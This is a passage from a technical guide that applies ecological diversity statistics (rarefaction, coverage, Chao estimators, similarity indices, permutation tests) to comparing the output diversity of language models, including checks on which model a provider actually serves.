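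Equal coverage preserves ratios that equal sample sizes distort. Wide is equivalent to ten models like Narrow pooled together, with no answers in common. If an evaluator draws ten outputs from each model, Narrow's five answers share ten draws, but each group of five answers in Wide gets only one draw on average. The sample from Wide then contains only about twice as many distinct answers as the sample from Narrow. A sample that covers 89% of Wide's probability covers 89% of each group on average, so it contains ten times as many distinct answers as a sample with the same coverage of Narrow. Narrow reaches this coverage after 10 draws, with an average of 4.46 distinct answers, and Wide reaches it after about 110, with 44.6.

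Chao and colleagues prove that expected diversity of any order obeys the replication principle at equal coverage but not at equal sample size. Diversity ratios at equal coverage are therefore meaningful, though they may not match the ratio of total richness. At 87% coverage, Wide shows 43.4 categories and Tailed, which needs about 265 draws to get there, shows 74.5. The ratio of Tailed to Wide is 1.7, compared with a true ratio of 2.02. With 100 draws from each, the sample ratio is 0.93.

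In Chao and Jost's reanalysis of beetles from two Costa Rican forest sites, the old-growth site is 1.6 times as rich in species as the second-growth site at equal sample size, and 3.6 times as rich at equal coverage. The old-growth sample has 112 species among 237 beetles and the second-growth sample has 140 among 976, so the second-growth site appears richer in the raw counts. Rarefying the second-growth sample to 237 beetles leaves 70 species. The old-growth sample has a coverage of only 65%, which the second-growth sample reaches with 56 beetles and 31 species.

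### Why one level of coverage is not enough

The ranking can also change with the level of coverage. The table shows the expected number of categories from Wide and Tailed at several levels.

| Sample coverage | Draws from Wide | Categories, Wide | Draws from Tailed | Categories, Tailed | Tailed ÷ Wide |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 34 | 25.0 | 5 | 3.6 | 0.14 |
| 0.66 | 53 | 33.0 | 77 | 33.0 | 1.00 |
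| 0.75 | 69 | 37.5 | 138 | 51.0 | 1.36 |
| 0.87 | 100 | 43.4 | 265 | 74.5 | 1.72 |
| 0.95 | 148 | 47.5 | 459 | 91.0 | 1.92 |
| 0.99 | 228 | 49.5 | 780 | 99.0 | 2.00 |

Below a coverage of 0.66, Wide appears richer than Tailed. Tailed's common answer provides half of the coverage, so a sample can reach 0.5 with hardly any of the rare answers. An evaluator who standardized to a coverage of 0.6 would therefore rank the two models' richness incorrectly, just as they would with 100 draws from each.

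Chao and Jost showed that richness curves cross the same number of times whether plotted against sample size or coverage. The coverage method finds each crossing with less data. Wide and Tailed cross at 117 draws each (234 in total) at equal sample size, but after about 130 draws in total at equal coverage. At orders 1 and 2, the number of crossings can differ between the two methods, and the methods may rank the models differently.

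An evaluator should therefore publish the whole curve for each model and say where the curves cross, if they do. Even when they don't cross, the ratio between them can vary a lot. In Chao and Jost's bird data, a woodland had 2.4 times as many species as a heath at 59% coverage, but 1.7 times as many at 94%.

The curve cannot show crossings beyond the data. Suppose 1% of Wide's outputs were garbled and spread evenly over 1,000 extra categories. Its richness would rise to 1,050, over ten times Tailed's. At 95% coverage, Wide would still show only about 50 categories, compared with 91 for Tailed. The equal-coverage comparison correctly describes the first 95% of each model's outputs, but it reveals almost nothing about the garbled ones.

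Coverage also depends on the sampling frame. Lindholm and Close used a target coverage of 80% to correct for the scarcity of small animals among North American mammal fossils and found no consistent improvement. They suggest that coverage estimates cannot account for changes in what was available to sample, because collectors' interests and preservation conditions both varied. Decoding filters create a similar problem for language models. Under the min-p setting described earlier, Tailed can give only one answer, so a single draw has 100% coverage.

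### Extrapolating and choosing a common level

Rarefaction shrinks every sample to the level of the least complete one. Chao and colleagues reduce the loss of information by also extrapolating the smaller samples. For richness, they use the Chao1 estimate of the number of unseen categories, u, to predict how many will appear in m* further outputs:

expected categories in n + m* outputs = observed categories + u × [1 − (1 − f1/(nu + f1))^m*]

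For the 20 answers, u is 3.8, so 20 further outputs should bring the total from 8 to 10.4. At order 1, the extrapolated entropy is a weighted average of the plug-in entropy and the Chao–Wang–Jost estimate, with weights n/(n + m*) and m*/(n + m*). At order 2, the Hill number for any sample size m, larger or smaller than n, is 1/(1/m + (1 − 1/m)S), where S is the share of matching pairs. The coverage formula is

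coverage at n + m* outputs ≈ 1 − (f1/n) × [(n − 1)f1 / ((n − 1)f1 + 2f2)]^(m* + 1)

| The 20 answers | Rarefied to 10 | Observed, 20 | Extrapolated to 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 5.5 | 8 | 10.4 |
| Order 1 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 6.7 |
| Order 2 | 3.7 | 4.3 | 4.8 |
| Sample coverage | 0.69 | 0.81 | 0.93 |

Chao and colleagues advise against extrapolating richness beyond about double the sample size, because Chao1 is only a lower bound. The model described earlier has 50 answers of probability 0.01 and 500 of probability 0.001. From its expected counts in 100 draws, the formula predicts 133 distinct answers in 200 draws, close to the true average of 134. For 1,000 draws it predicts 248, well below the true average of 366. For orders 1 and 2, Chao and colleagues consider extrapolation safe to any sample size. That advice assumes a reasonably large starting sample, since the underlying estimates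 can be badly wrong with ten outputs.

Their full procedure has three steps:

1. For each of orders 0, 1 and 2, plot every sample's diversity against sample size, using rarefaction below n and extrapolation above it. Compare the curves up to a common "base size".
2. Plot coverage against sample size, to see how complete each sample is and how many outputs each model needs to reach a given coverage.
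3. Plot diversity against coverage, and compare the curves up to a common "base coverage".

The base size is the largest sample size or double the smallest, whichever is greater. With 100 outputs from one model and 150 from another, it is 200. The base coverage is the highest coverage of any observed sample or the lowest coverage that any sample would reach if doubled, whichever is greater. These rules use all the data, but they can extend a small sample too far. With 100 and 500 outputs, the base size is 500, five times the smaller sample. Comparisons of richness should then stop at about 200 outputs, unless the evaluator can collect more.

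### Spider data for checking a program

Chao and colleagues demonstrate the procedure on spider counts from two groups of forest plots, one where researchers had killed hemlock trees by girdling them (cutting through the bark) and left them standing, and one where they had logged the trees. Anyone writing code for these calculations can test it on the same counts.

| Plots | Spiders | Number of spiders of each species |
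|---|---|---|
| Girdled | 168 | 46, 22, 17, 15, 15, 9, 8, 6, 6, 4, four species with 2, twelve with 1 |
| Logged | 252 | 88, 22, 16, 15, 13, 10, 8, 8, 7, 7, 7, 5, 4, 4, 4, 3, 3, 3, 3, four species with 2, fourteen with 1 |

A correct program should give these results:

| Measure | Girdled, 168 | Logged, 252 | Logged, rarefied to 168 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order 0 | 26 | 37 | 31.71 |
| Order 1 | 12.06 | 14.42 | 13.83 |
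| Order 2 | 7.84 | 6.76 | 6.68 |
| Sample coverage | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.93 |

Rarefying to 168 spiders reduces the logged plots' lead in richness from 11 species to about 6. At order 2, the girdled plots are more diverse, because one species makes up 35% of the spiders in the logged plots.

The base size is 336 spiders, double the smaller sample. At that size, the extrapolation formula gives 34.7 species for the girdled plots and 41.2 for the logged plots. The base coverage is 96%, which the girdled plots reach at 336 spiders. The logged plots need about 437 spiders to reach it and would then have about 45.4 species. In Chao and colleagues' analysis, the 95% confidence bands for richness overlapped at equal sample size but did not overlap at equal coverage between 50% and 96%. The equal-coverage comparison is therefore stronger evidence that the logged plots were richer.

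### The dispute over rarefaction

Microbiologists have argued about rarefaction for over a decade. The number of DNA sequences they get per sample can vary a hundredfold within one study for technical reasons. McMurdie and Holmes (2014), in *Waste Not, Want Not*, criticized the common practice of randomly cutting every sample to the same size and discarding any that were too small. They called it "statistically inadmissible" because it throws away valid data.

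McMurdie and Holmes's main example concerns proportions. Suppose one model refuses 65 of 100 requests and another refuses 540 of 1,000. By a standard test, a difference this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time if the true refusal rates were equal. If the evaluator cuts the second sample to 100 and finds 54 refusals, the figure rises to about 11%. The cut discards evidence without reducing bias, because an observed proportion is an unbiased estimate at any sample size. The example doesn't apply to observed richness, which has a bias that depends on sample size. McMurdie and Holmes themselves distinguish a single random cut from rarefaction curves, which they accept for studying richness in some settings.

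Critics replied that repeating the subsampling solves much of the problem. *Enhancing diversity analysis by repeatedly rarefying next generation sequencing data* (Cameron, Schmidt and colleagues, 2021) notes that many repeated subsamples together represent all the observed sequences in proportion and show how much the result varies by chance. Schloss reran McMurdie and Holmes's simulations and found that repeated subsampling gave more accurate and less variable results than a single subsample. He also found that the original test had discarded the smallest 15% of samples only when rarefying, then counted the discarded samples as errors. The exact formula for richness improves on repeated subsampling because it uses every count and adds no random noise.

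Willis (2019), in *Rarefaction, Alpha Diversity, and Statistics*, raises a different objection, which repeating the rarefaction does not resolve. She argues that diversity is an unknown property of an environment, and that researchers should estimate it and report the uncertainty. Rarefied richness is still biased, and environments with equal richness can look unequal at the same sample size, as the two woodlands did. Willis recommends adding an estimate of the number of unseen species to each sample's observed count, then comparing the totals while accounting for their standard errors.

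Willis, Bunge and Whitman (2015), in *Inference for changes in biodiversity*, had already developed a statistical model for such comparisons. It uses methods from meta-analysis, which combines the results of several studies, and gives more weight to more precise estimates. It also separates real variation between communities from errors in estimating their richness. Using it, they concluded that an antibiotic had reduced the richness of gut bacteria.

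Willis is right about the bias, but her solution depends on good estimates of richness and realistic standard errors. Haegeman and colleagues' soil example showed that a sample may contain no information about the rarest species, and a standard error calculated from that sample can't show that the information is missing.

*Rarefaction is currently the best approach to control for uneven sequencing effort* (Schloss, 2024) compared rarefaction with its alternatives in simulations based on 12 real data sets. Schloss first generated samples of different sizes from the same community, so that any difference in diversity would be an error. The richness estimators still tended to give higher values for larger samples, but rarefaction did not. When he put the smaller half of the samples in one group and the larger half in another, only rarefaction consistently kept false positives near the intended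 5%. It was also the best at detecting a real difference when he removed 3% of the species from one group.

These results are good evidence that rarefaction prevents unequal sample sizes from creating false differences. They do not address Willis's objection, because Schloss's false-positive tests compared samples from identical communities. Rarefaction will necessarily pass such a test, since equal-sized subsamples from the same community have the same expected richness. Willis is concerned with communities that have equal richness but different distributions, and Schloss's comparison of faecal and ocean bacteria shows that rarefaction can mislead when distributions differ.

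*Rarefaction is better than robust Aitchison PCA* (Schloss, 2026) reports that rarefaction also outperforms a newer family of techniques based on ratios between species' abundances.

### Applying this to language models

Much of the dispute over rarefaction arises because microbiologists cannot fully control how many sequences they get from each sample. Schloss regards rarefaction as the best method short of getting exactly the same number from each. An evaluator of language models can usually collect the same number of outputs from each model. If one model has 1,000 outputs and another has 100, it is better to request 900 more from the second than to discard 900 from the first. The extra outputs must come from the same sampling frame as the first 100.

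Willis's objection applies fully to language models, because drawing the same number of outputs from each model doesn't make the samples equally complete. Spending the same budget on equal coverage is often better. Suppose an evaluator can afford 365 outputs from Wide and Tailed combined. Splitting them evenly would yield about 49 categories from Wide and 61 from Tailed, a ratio of 1.25. Equalizing coverage instead, with 100 outputs from Wide and 265 from Tailed, would give a ratio of 1.72, much closer to the true ratio of 2.02.

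The evaluator doesn't know in advance how many outputs to draw from each model, but can sample in batches and stop sampling each model when its estimated coverage reaches a target. Chao and colleagues note that equally complete samples can be compared directly, without rarefaction or extrapolation. Each model still needs a minimum sample size, because a very small sample can look complete when it is not.

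McMurdie and Holmes's objection still holds when an evaluator wants the rate of one behaviour, such as refusal. The estimate should then use all the outputs, even if the two models' sample sizes differ.

Rarefaction remains useful when an evaluator can't collect more outputs, for example because a company has withdrawn the model, or when filtering out invalid outputs leaves samples of different sizes. The evaluator needs the count for every category in each prompt. A published total such as "37 distinct answers in 252 outputs" is not enough, because the number of distinct answers expected in 168 outputs depends on how often each answer appeared.

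## Measuring how far two models' outputs differ

Two models can be equally diverse without having a single answer in common, so comparing their diversity does not show how similar their outputs are. Ecologists compare the species at two sites with indices of similarity or dissimilarity, and an evaluator can compute the same indices from category counts. Small samples, which usually make each model look less diverse than it is, also make two models look more different than they are.

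### Common measures of difference

The 20 answers used as an example in the last two sections fall into eight categories, here labelled A to H. Suppose a second model also gives 20 answers to the same prompt:

| Category | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J | K | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 8 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Second model | 5 | 6 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

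*Jaccard similarity* is the number of categories that occur in both samples divided by the number that occur in at least one. Here it is 4/12, or 0.33. *Sørensen similarity* is the number of shared categories divided by the average number of categories per sample, which here is 4/8, or 0.50. Neither measure accounts for how often each category occurs.

*Total variation* does take frequencies into account. If p̂ᵢ and q̂ᵢ are the observed frequencies of category i in the two samples, then

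total variation = ½ Σ |p̂ᵢ − q̂ᵢ|

This measure ranges from 0 for samples with identical frequencies to 1 for samples that share no categories, and is 0.45 in the example. When calculated from the models' true probabilities, it is the most that the two models can differ in their probability of giving an answer from the same set of categories.

*Bray–Curtis dissimilarity* adds up the differences between the raw counts and divides by the total number of outputs. It equals total variation when the samples are the same size. But with 100 outputs from one model and 1,000 from another, it is at least 900/1,100, or 0.82, even if the frequencies are identical. An evaluator with unequal samples should convert the counts to frequencies first.

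*Jensen–Shannon divergence* is the entropy of the two samples' averaged frequencies minus the average of the two samples' entropies. In the example this is 1.998 − 1.785, or 0.213. The maximum is ln 2, or 0.693.

### Two samples from the same model

An evaluator who draws two samples from one model would like these measures to show no difference, but they almost always show one. Suppose the model has R equally likely categories, and each has a chance c of appearing in a sample. Two independent samples share Rc² categories on average, and together they contain R(2c − c²). Dividing the first number by the second gives

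expected Jaccard similarity ≈ c/(2 − c)

For ten draws from Wide, c is 0.18 and the expected similarity is 0.10. The table gives averages for two samples from the same model, so with complete information every Jaccard similarity would be 1 and every total variation would be 0.

| Outputs in each sample | Jaccard, Narrow | Jaccard, Wide | Jaccard, Tailed | Total variation, Narrow | Total variation, Wide | Total variation, Tailed |
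|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.81 | 0.10 | 0.12 | 0.35 | 0.83 | 0.56 |
| 50 | 1.00 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 0.16 | 0.52 | 0.44 |
| 100 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| 200 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.47 | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.28 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.12 | 0.13 |

Drawing equal numbers of outputs does not prevent this error, because the error depends on the model's diversity. Suppose a variant of Narrow gives one of the five answers 40% of the time and each of the others 15% of the time. The true total variation between Narrow and its variant is 0.20, and samples of 100 outputs from each give an average estimate of 0.22. Two samples of 100 from Wide give a higher average estimate, 0.38, even though they come from the same model.

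The size of the error is predictable. Venrick, in *Percent Similarity*, derived an equation for the similarity expected between repeated samples of plankton. For independent draws, it implies

expected total variation ≈ 0.564 × Σ √(pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)/n)

This equation gives 0.11 for Narrow and 0.39 for Wide at 100 outputs, close to the exact averages in the table. Diverse models have larger errors because every category adds to the sum. Because of the square root, halving the error takes four times as many outputs. Reducing it to 0.05 for Wide would take about 6,200 outputs in each sample. Venrick checked a version of the equation on ten samples of diatoms, a type of algae, from the North Pacific. It predicted a similarity (one minus total variation) of 0.910, and five random pairs averaged 0.923.

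Jensen–Shannon divergence has the same problem. The divergence between two samples of 100 outputs averages 0.01 when both come from Narrow, but 0.15 when both come from Wide, which is over a fifth of the maximum.

Incomplete samples also exaggerate real differences. Larremore (2019), in *Bayes-optimal estimation of overlap between populations of fixed size*, gives the example of two populations that have ten species each and share five. Their true Jaccard similarity is 0.33. If each sample misses one species, the average measured similarity falls to 0.29.

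### Wolda's simulations

Wolda (1981), in *Similarity Indices, Sample Size and Diversity*, tested how widespread the problem is. He simulated four insect faunas of 100,000 individuals each, with 150, 380, 580 and 750 species. Their abundances followed the log series, a standard pattern with a few common species and many rare ones. From each fauna he drew five random samples each of 100, 200, 500 and 1,000 individuals, and two of 5,000. For all 231 pairs of samples from each fauna, he calculated 22 indices, including Sørensen similarity, Bray–Curtis, several correlation coefficients and versions that use the logarithms of the counts.

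Researchers usually judge a similarity index against its theoretical maximum, the value for two identical samples. Wolda argued that they should instead use the expected maximum, the average value for two random samples from the same fauna. The two maxima differed for every index, by an amount that depended on sample size and diversity. The expected maximum varied substantially for every index he pursued except Morisita's, which stayed close to 1. He dropped an index based on squared differences early on because it gave a similarity of 0.98 to two samples of 100 species with none in common.

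The effect can be large when species abundances follow a log series. Pooling two samples of n individuals from one fauna gives a sample of 2n. If S(n) is the number of species expected in n individuals, the two samples should therefore share 2S(n) − S(2n) species. For samples of 100, the expected Sørensen similarity is about 0.68 in the least diverse of Wolda's faunas and 0.40 in the most diverse. For samples of 5,000, it rises to 0.88 and 0.82.

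When the two samples differed in size, enlarging either one raised the expected maximum of some similarity indices, including the one that equals one minus total variation. For most of the other indices, including Bray–Curtis on raw counts, enlarging the smaller sample raised the expected maximum, but enlarging the larger sample lowered it. Adding outputs from the model with the larger sample can therefore make two models look less alike.

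Wolda also described how this had probably misled the ecologist Hanski, who found that samples of dung beetles were more similar when they contained more individuals. Hanski suggested several biological consequences, though he mentioned that the correlation might be an artefact. Wolda replied that the index produces such a correlation automatically. An evaluator who finds that models agree more on the prompts with the most outputs could also mistake an effect of sample size for a real pattern.

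### Why Morisita's index is different

Morisita's index compares how often outputs match between samples with how often they match within samples:

Morisita's index = 2 × (match rate between samples) / (match rate within first + match rate within second)

The evaluator pairs every output from one model with every output from the other and calculates the share of pairs that match. In the example, 68 of the 400 pairs match, a rate of 0.170. The match rate within each sample is the unbiased Simpson index, which is 0.189 for the first model and 29/190, or 0.153, for the second. Dividing the between-sample rate by the mean of the two within-sample rates gives a similarity index of 0.99, while the Jaccard similarity is 0.33.

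Each of the three match rates is an unbiased estimate at any sample size. If the two models have identical distributions, all three true rates are equal and the true index is 1. The index is a ratio of these estimates, so it is not exactly unbiased, but its bias is small once the samples contain many matches. A simplified version, Morisita–Horn, uses the plug-in Simpson index, so it is too low in small samples. For two samples from Wide, it gives about 0.17 with ten outputs each and 0.67 with 100 each.

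Removing the bias leaves the index with no fixed upper limit. Comparing the first model's sample with an exact copy of itself gives 1.21, because the copies produce extra matches between samples. Wolda considered this a smaller problem than having to correct the other indices for sample size and diversity.

Morisita's index fails when matches are scarce. In 15% of cases, neither of two samples of ten from Wide contains a repeated answer, so calculating the index requires dividing by zero. In another 12% of cases, the index is zero because the samples share no answer. It can also be far too high. If one sample has a single repeated answer, the other has none, and three pairs of answers match between the samples, the index is 2.7. Wolda thought there was no point in calculating any similarity index from samples of fewer than 100 individuals unless diversity was very low.

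The Morisita index also mostly reflects the most common categories, and larger samples do not fix this. Suppose a second model gives the same common answer as Tailed half the time but has 100 rare answers of its own. The true total variation between the two models is 0.5, because half of each model's outputs are answers that the other never gives, but their true Morisita similarity is 0.99. Wolda warned that the index is very sensitive to changes in the more common species and often gives an erratic picture.

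### The self-comparison baseline

The simplest safeguard is a *self-comparison baseline*, which is the dissimilarity between two independent samples from one model, each as large as the samples in the main comparison. If an evaluator compares two models using 100 outputs from each, they should also draw a second 100 from each model and compute the same measure between each model's two samples. Repeating the calculation with many random splits of each model's 200 outputs makes the baseline less noisy.

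For Jaccard similarity, the evaluator can calculate the average over all possible splits without drawing any of them. Rarefaction gives the expected number of categories in half the outputs. As in Wolda's situation, the number of categories the two halves share is twice the count for one half, minus the count for the whole. Half of the first model's 20 answers contain 5.48 categories on average, and all 20 contain eight. The halves therefore share an average of 2 × 5.48 − 8, or about 2.97, categories, and the average Jaccard similarity is 2.97/8, or 0.37. This baseline is for samples of ten, so it can't be used for samples of 20.

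The baseline assumes that both samples come from the same sampling frame and are drawn independently. If stored responses appear in both samples, the baseline dissimilarity will be too low. If one sample comes from a later version of the model, the baseline will include a real change between versions.

Two models with clearly different baselines at the same sample size cannot have the same output distribution, because the expected baseline depends only on the distribution and the sample size. If the baselines are similar, a dissimilarity between the models that is larger than both baselines suggests that their distributions differ.

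Subtracting the baseline from the measured difference does not, in general, give the true difference. For Tailed and its twin, samples of 100 give an average total variation of 0.53, and Tailed's baseline is 0.36. Subtracting leaves 0.16 (calculated before rounding), but the true value is 0.50. Most of the error in the baseline comes from rare answers that happen to appear in only one of two samples from the same model. Tailed and its twin share no rare answers, so this error barely affects their comparison, and subtracting the baseline removes real difference.

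Dividing by the baseline can be worse. With ten outputs from each, Tailed and its twin have a Sørensen similarity of about 0.17, because both samples nearly always contain the common answer. Tailed's baseline similarity is 0.21, so the ratio is 0.81. This wrongly suggests that the two models share most of their answers, when they share only one out of 101.

Subtraction does work for the squared distance between two distributions, Σ(pᵢ − qᵢ)². This equals the sum of the two within-model match rates minus twice the between-model match rate, and all three rates have unbiased estimates. In the example it is 0.189 + 0.153 − 0.340, or about 0.002. However, its size is hard to interpret. Two models with no answers in common have a squared distance of 2 if each always gives the same answer, but only 0.04 if each has 50 equally likely answers.

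### Testing whether two models differ at all

A baseline shows the typical difference between two samples from one model, but an evaluator also needs to know how much that difference varies by chance. A permutation test answers this directly:

1. Choose a measure of difference and compute it for the two samples.
2. Pool all the outputs and divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
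3. Compute the measure for the two groups.
4. Repeat the second and third steps many times, and count how often the random groups differ at least as much as the real samples.

If the two models have the same output distribution, the labels showing which model wrote each output are arbitrary, so the actual division of the pooled outputs into two samples should look like any other division into samples of the same sizes. The p-value is the share of divisions that give a difference at least as large as the actual one.

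In the example, the two models share four of 12 categories. When the 40 answers are randomly divided into two groups, the groups share 4.8 categories on average, and four or fewer in about a third of the divisions. The average total variation between the random groups is 0.40, compared with 0.45 between the real samples. The real samples are therefore quite compatible with two models that behave identically, though a researcher who looked only at the Jaccard similarity of 0.33 might conclude that the models give mostly different answers.

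The test assumes that outputs are interchangeable when the models are the same. Answers to different prompts are not interchangeable, so an evaluator using several prompts should shuffle outputs only within each prompt. If a model gives its answers in lists, the evaluator should shuffle whole lists. The bias in total variation and Jaccard similarity does not cause false alarms here, because it affects the random divisions and the real samples in the same way.

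A large p-value does not show that two models are the same. Suppose each model has 50 equally likely answers, with none in common, and an evaluator draws ten outputs from each. In 15% of cases, all 20 outputs are different. Every random division of the outputs then looks like the real one, and no measure based on matching categories can detect that the models have nothing in common. A huge sample can also produce a tiny p-value for a difference too small to matter. The p-value is evidence about whether a difference exists, so the evaluator must estimate the size of the difference separately.

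### Checking which model a provider serves

The same kind of test can show whether a company that sells access to a model is running the version it advertises. Providers may *quantize* a model (store its weights with less numerical precision) to save money, or substitute another model without telling users.

In *Model Equality Testing*, Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024) compared a sample of outputs from the provider with one from a trusted copy. Their measure, maximum mean discrepancy, uses a score for how similar two outputs are. It adds together the average similarity within each of the two samples, then subtracts twice the average similarity between them. If the score is 1 for identical texts and 0 for all others, the result is the squared distance used in the previous example. Long texts almost never match exactly, so they used a score that counts the positions at which two outputs have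 the same token. This score can detect differences even when no outputs match exactly, although in principle two different distributions could have a discrepancy of zero.

Gao and colleagues asked five models to continue passages from Wikipedia. They tested the method on versions of the models with reduced numerical precision and on versions with a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern that identifies the text's source. With 25 prompts and an average of ten outputs per prompt, the test had a median power (the chance of detecting a real difference) of 77.4% at a 5% false-alarm rate. It was much weaker against the mildest reduction in precision, to 16 bits. In a harder version that compared characters instead of tokens, the test detected every swap between models from different families, but only about three-quarters of the swaps between some closely related Llama models. Gao and colleagues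 then tested 31 commercial services that offered Llama models in the summer of 2024, and found that the outputs of 11 differed from those of Meta's released weights.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) later reported that for smaller models the test's power against quantization stayed below 20% and was usually close to 5%, the false-alarm rate. Two copies of the same model could also produce considerably different outputs because providers run them with different software. A significant result is therefore evidence that the output distributions differ, but not necessarily that the provider has substituted another model.

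*DiFR* (2025) describes an alternative by Zhu and colleagues. For each prompt, the auditor gets one output from the provider and typically 100 from a trusted local copy of the model, then ranks the provider's output among the local ones by probability under the local model. If the two models match, every rank should be equally common. This takes very few outputs from the provider, but the auditor needs a local copy whose probabilities it can read. In *DiFR*'s own method, the provider and the auditor use the same random seed, which makes generation almost deterministic, so the auditor can check individual outputs instead of comparing distributions. This is a stricter test, but the provider must cooperate on seeds, and the test does not measure how far two different models' answers overlap.

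### Estimating shared categories not yet seen

Jaccard similarity is too low partly because one or both samples may lack a category that both models can produce. *A new statistical approach for assessing similarity of species composition* (Chao, Chazdon and Shen, 2005) introduced an estimator, usually called Chao–Jaccard, that uses singletons and doubletons to allow for these missing categories.

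Chao–Jaccard measures overlap by probability and not by the number of categories. Let U be the chance that an output from the first model belongs to a category that both models can produce, and let V be the same chance for the second model. Then

Chao–Jaccard similarity = UV / (U + V − UV)

A plug-in estimate of U is the share of the first model's outputs in categories that appear in both samples. In the example this is 15/20, or 0.75, and for V it is 14/20, or 0.70. These are usually too low, because some of the remaining outputs belong to categories that the other model can produce but has not produced yet. Let g1 and g2 be the numbers of shared categories that appear exactly once and exactly twice in the second sample, and let m be its size. The adjustment adds to U

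((m − 1)/m) × (g1/(2g2)) × (share of the first sample in the g1 categories)

In the example, g1 and g2 are both 1. Category C, the shared category that appears once in the second sample, makes up 10% of the first. The adjustment is therefore 0.95 × 0.5 × 0.10, or about 0.05, which raises U to 0.80. The equivalent calculation raises V to 0.75. Together, the two adjustments raise the Chao–Jaccard similarity from 0.57 to 0.63.

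Like Chao1, and for the same reason, the method works best when rare categories have similar probabilities. With the expected counts for two samples of 100 from Wide, it gives the correct similarity of 1.00, whereas ordinary Jaccard similarity averages 0.77. *Abundance-based similarity indices and their estimation when there are unseen species* (Chao, Chazdon and colleagues, 2006) reports simulations in which the adjustment significantly reduced bias when the samples missed a substantial fraction of species.

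Very small samples are still a problem. Suppose two samples of ten from Wide each contain ten different answers and have two in common. No shared category appears twice, so g2 is zero. Replacing it with 1, a common convention, gives a similarity of 0.23, although the true similarity is 1. Like Chao1, the adjustment is sensitive to sorting errors.

Chao–Jaccard captures fewer kinds of difference than total variation. Two models that share all their categories have a similarity of 1, even if one refuses 99% of requests and the other 1%. For Tailed and its twin, U and V are both 0.5 and the true similarity is 0.33. This falls between the ordinary Jaccard similarity of 1/201 and Morisita's index of 0.99 because Chao–Jaccard counts the common answer by its probability but gives the unshared rare answers their full weight.

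### Standardizing dissimilarity to equal coverage

Ecologists also measure how much two sites differ by dividing their pooled diversity by their average diversity. This ratio, called beta diversity, is 1 if the sites are identical and 2 if they have no species in common. In the example, the pooled answers fall into 12 categories and each sample has eight, so the ratio at order 0 is 1.5. Subtracting 1 gives 0.5, which is one minus the Sørensen similarity. At order 1 the ratio is 1.24, and its logarithm is the Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.213.

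The ratio is biased by sampling because the pooled sample is more complete than the separate ones. Two samples of ten from Wide contain 9.1 categories each on average, and 16.6 when pooled. The ratio is 1.8, as if the samples came from two models with hardly any answers in common. The pooled sample has 33% coverage, compared with 18% for each separate sample. At equal coverage, the pooled and average diversities are equal, so the ratio is 1.

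The iNEXT.beta3D software package applies this correction using the rarefaction and extrapolation methods described in the previous section. It estimates pooled and average diversity at the same coverage, then divides the first by the second. It does not offer a ratio at equal sample size, which *An Introduction to iNEXT.beta3D via Examples* describes as not statistically valid.

In the example, the estimated coverage is 0.85 for the pooled answers and 0.80 for the separate samples taken together. Rarefying the pooled answers from 40 to 25 lowers their coverage to 0.80 and the number of categories from 12 to 9.5. The ratio falls from 1.5 to 9.5/8, or 1.18, so the dissimilarity falls from 0.50 to 0.18. Most of the apparent difference came from comparing samples with different coverage.

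The method also works for the comparison where subtraction failed. At a coverage of 0.6, Tailed has 21 categories, and Tailed and its twin together have 41. The ratio is 1.95, close to the true value of 201/101, or 1.99.

The package includes a data set of trees at the edge and in the interior of a forest fragment in Brazil, which illustrates the coverage gap. The same sample covered an estimated 86% of the pooled forest but only 70% of the two habitats considered separately. At 70% coverage, the ratio at order 0 was 1.09 (95% confidence interval 0.93 to 1.25), so the data are compatible with no difference in species between the habitats.

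The ratio can still change with coverage. In a comparison of the edges of two forest fragments, it rose from 1.49 at 85% coverage to 1.58 at 90%. The evaluator should therefore report the ratio as a curve over coverage, as with the diversity of a single model. By default, the package stops the order-0 curve at the coverage that the separate samples would reach if they doubled in size. Its defaults also do not work when the observed coverage is below 50%, as it would be for two samples of ten from Wide.

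The method assumes independent draws and reliable coverage estimates. In *Measuring and Estimating Species Richness, Taxonomic and Phylogenetic Diversity*, Gotelli, Chao and Colwell (2024) recommend standardization mainly for dissimilarity at order 0. They write that statistical estimation can remove most of the bias at order 1, and that nearly unbiased estimates exist at order 2.

Ecologists have begun to use this approach in large studies. Decker, Uhler and colleagues (2026), in *Distance-decay reveals contrasting effects of land-use types on arthropod community homogenisation*, compared insects and related animals at 179 sites in southern Germany. Coverage varied between roughly 60% and 90%, so they standardized it to 80% before comparing types of land. Without this step, some of the variation between sites could have come from incomplete samples. Communities were most alike in managed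 grasslands, while those in towns and on arable land were at least as varied as those in forests at every order. The researchers had expected communities to become more alike with more intensive land use.

### Bayesian estimates of overlap

Bayesian methods estimate how many categories two models share and give a probability for each possible number. Larremore developed one for malaria parasites, which each carry about 60 variants of a certain gene. Suppose a laboratory finds 47 of one parasite's variants and 32 of another's, with 20 in common. A variant that both parasites carry has a 42% chance (47/60 × 32/60) of appearing in both samples, so the 20 found in both suggest that the parasites share about 48. The Sørensen similarity of the samples is only 0.51, which would correspond to about 30 shared variants.

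An evaluator rarely knows how many categories a model can produce. *Bayesian estimation of community size and overlap from random subsamples* (Johnson and Larremore, 2022) extends the method to estimate these totals as well, using the number of times each parasite variant appears. It assumes that all of a parasite's variants are equally likely to appear in the sample, and it starts from a *prior*, an initial estimate of the probable totals, based on 2,398 earlier parasite samples. When the samples were small and the true overlap was unusually large, the prior made the estimates too low.

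These assumptions suit a model like Narrow or Wide if the evaluator has good prior information about the number of answers. For a model like Tailed, the method would treat the repeated common answer as evidence that few categories exist and would underestimate the total.

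## Using scores based on word sequences or embeddings

Sorting outputs into categories takes work, and people can disagree about how to do it, so many researchers measure diversity from the words in the outputs or from their embeddings. Most of these scores still depend on sampling effort. Some rise and others fall as an evaluator collects more text, and the length of the outputs can matter as much as their number.

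### Distinct-n

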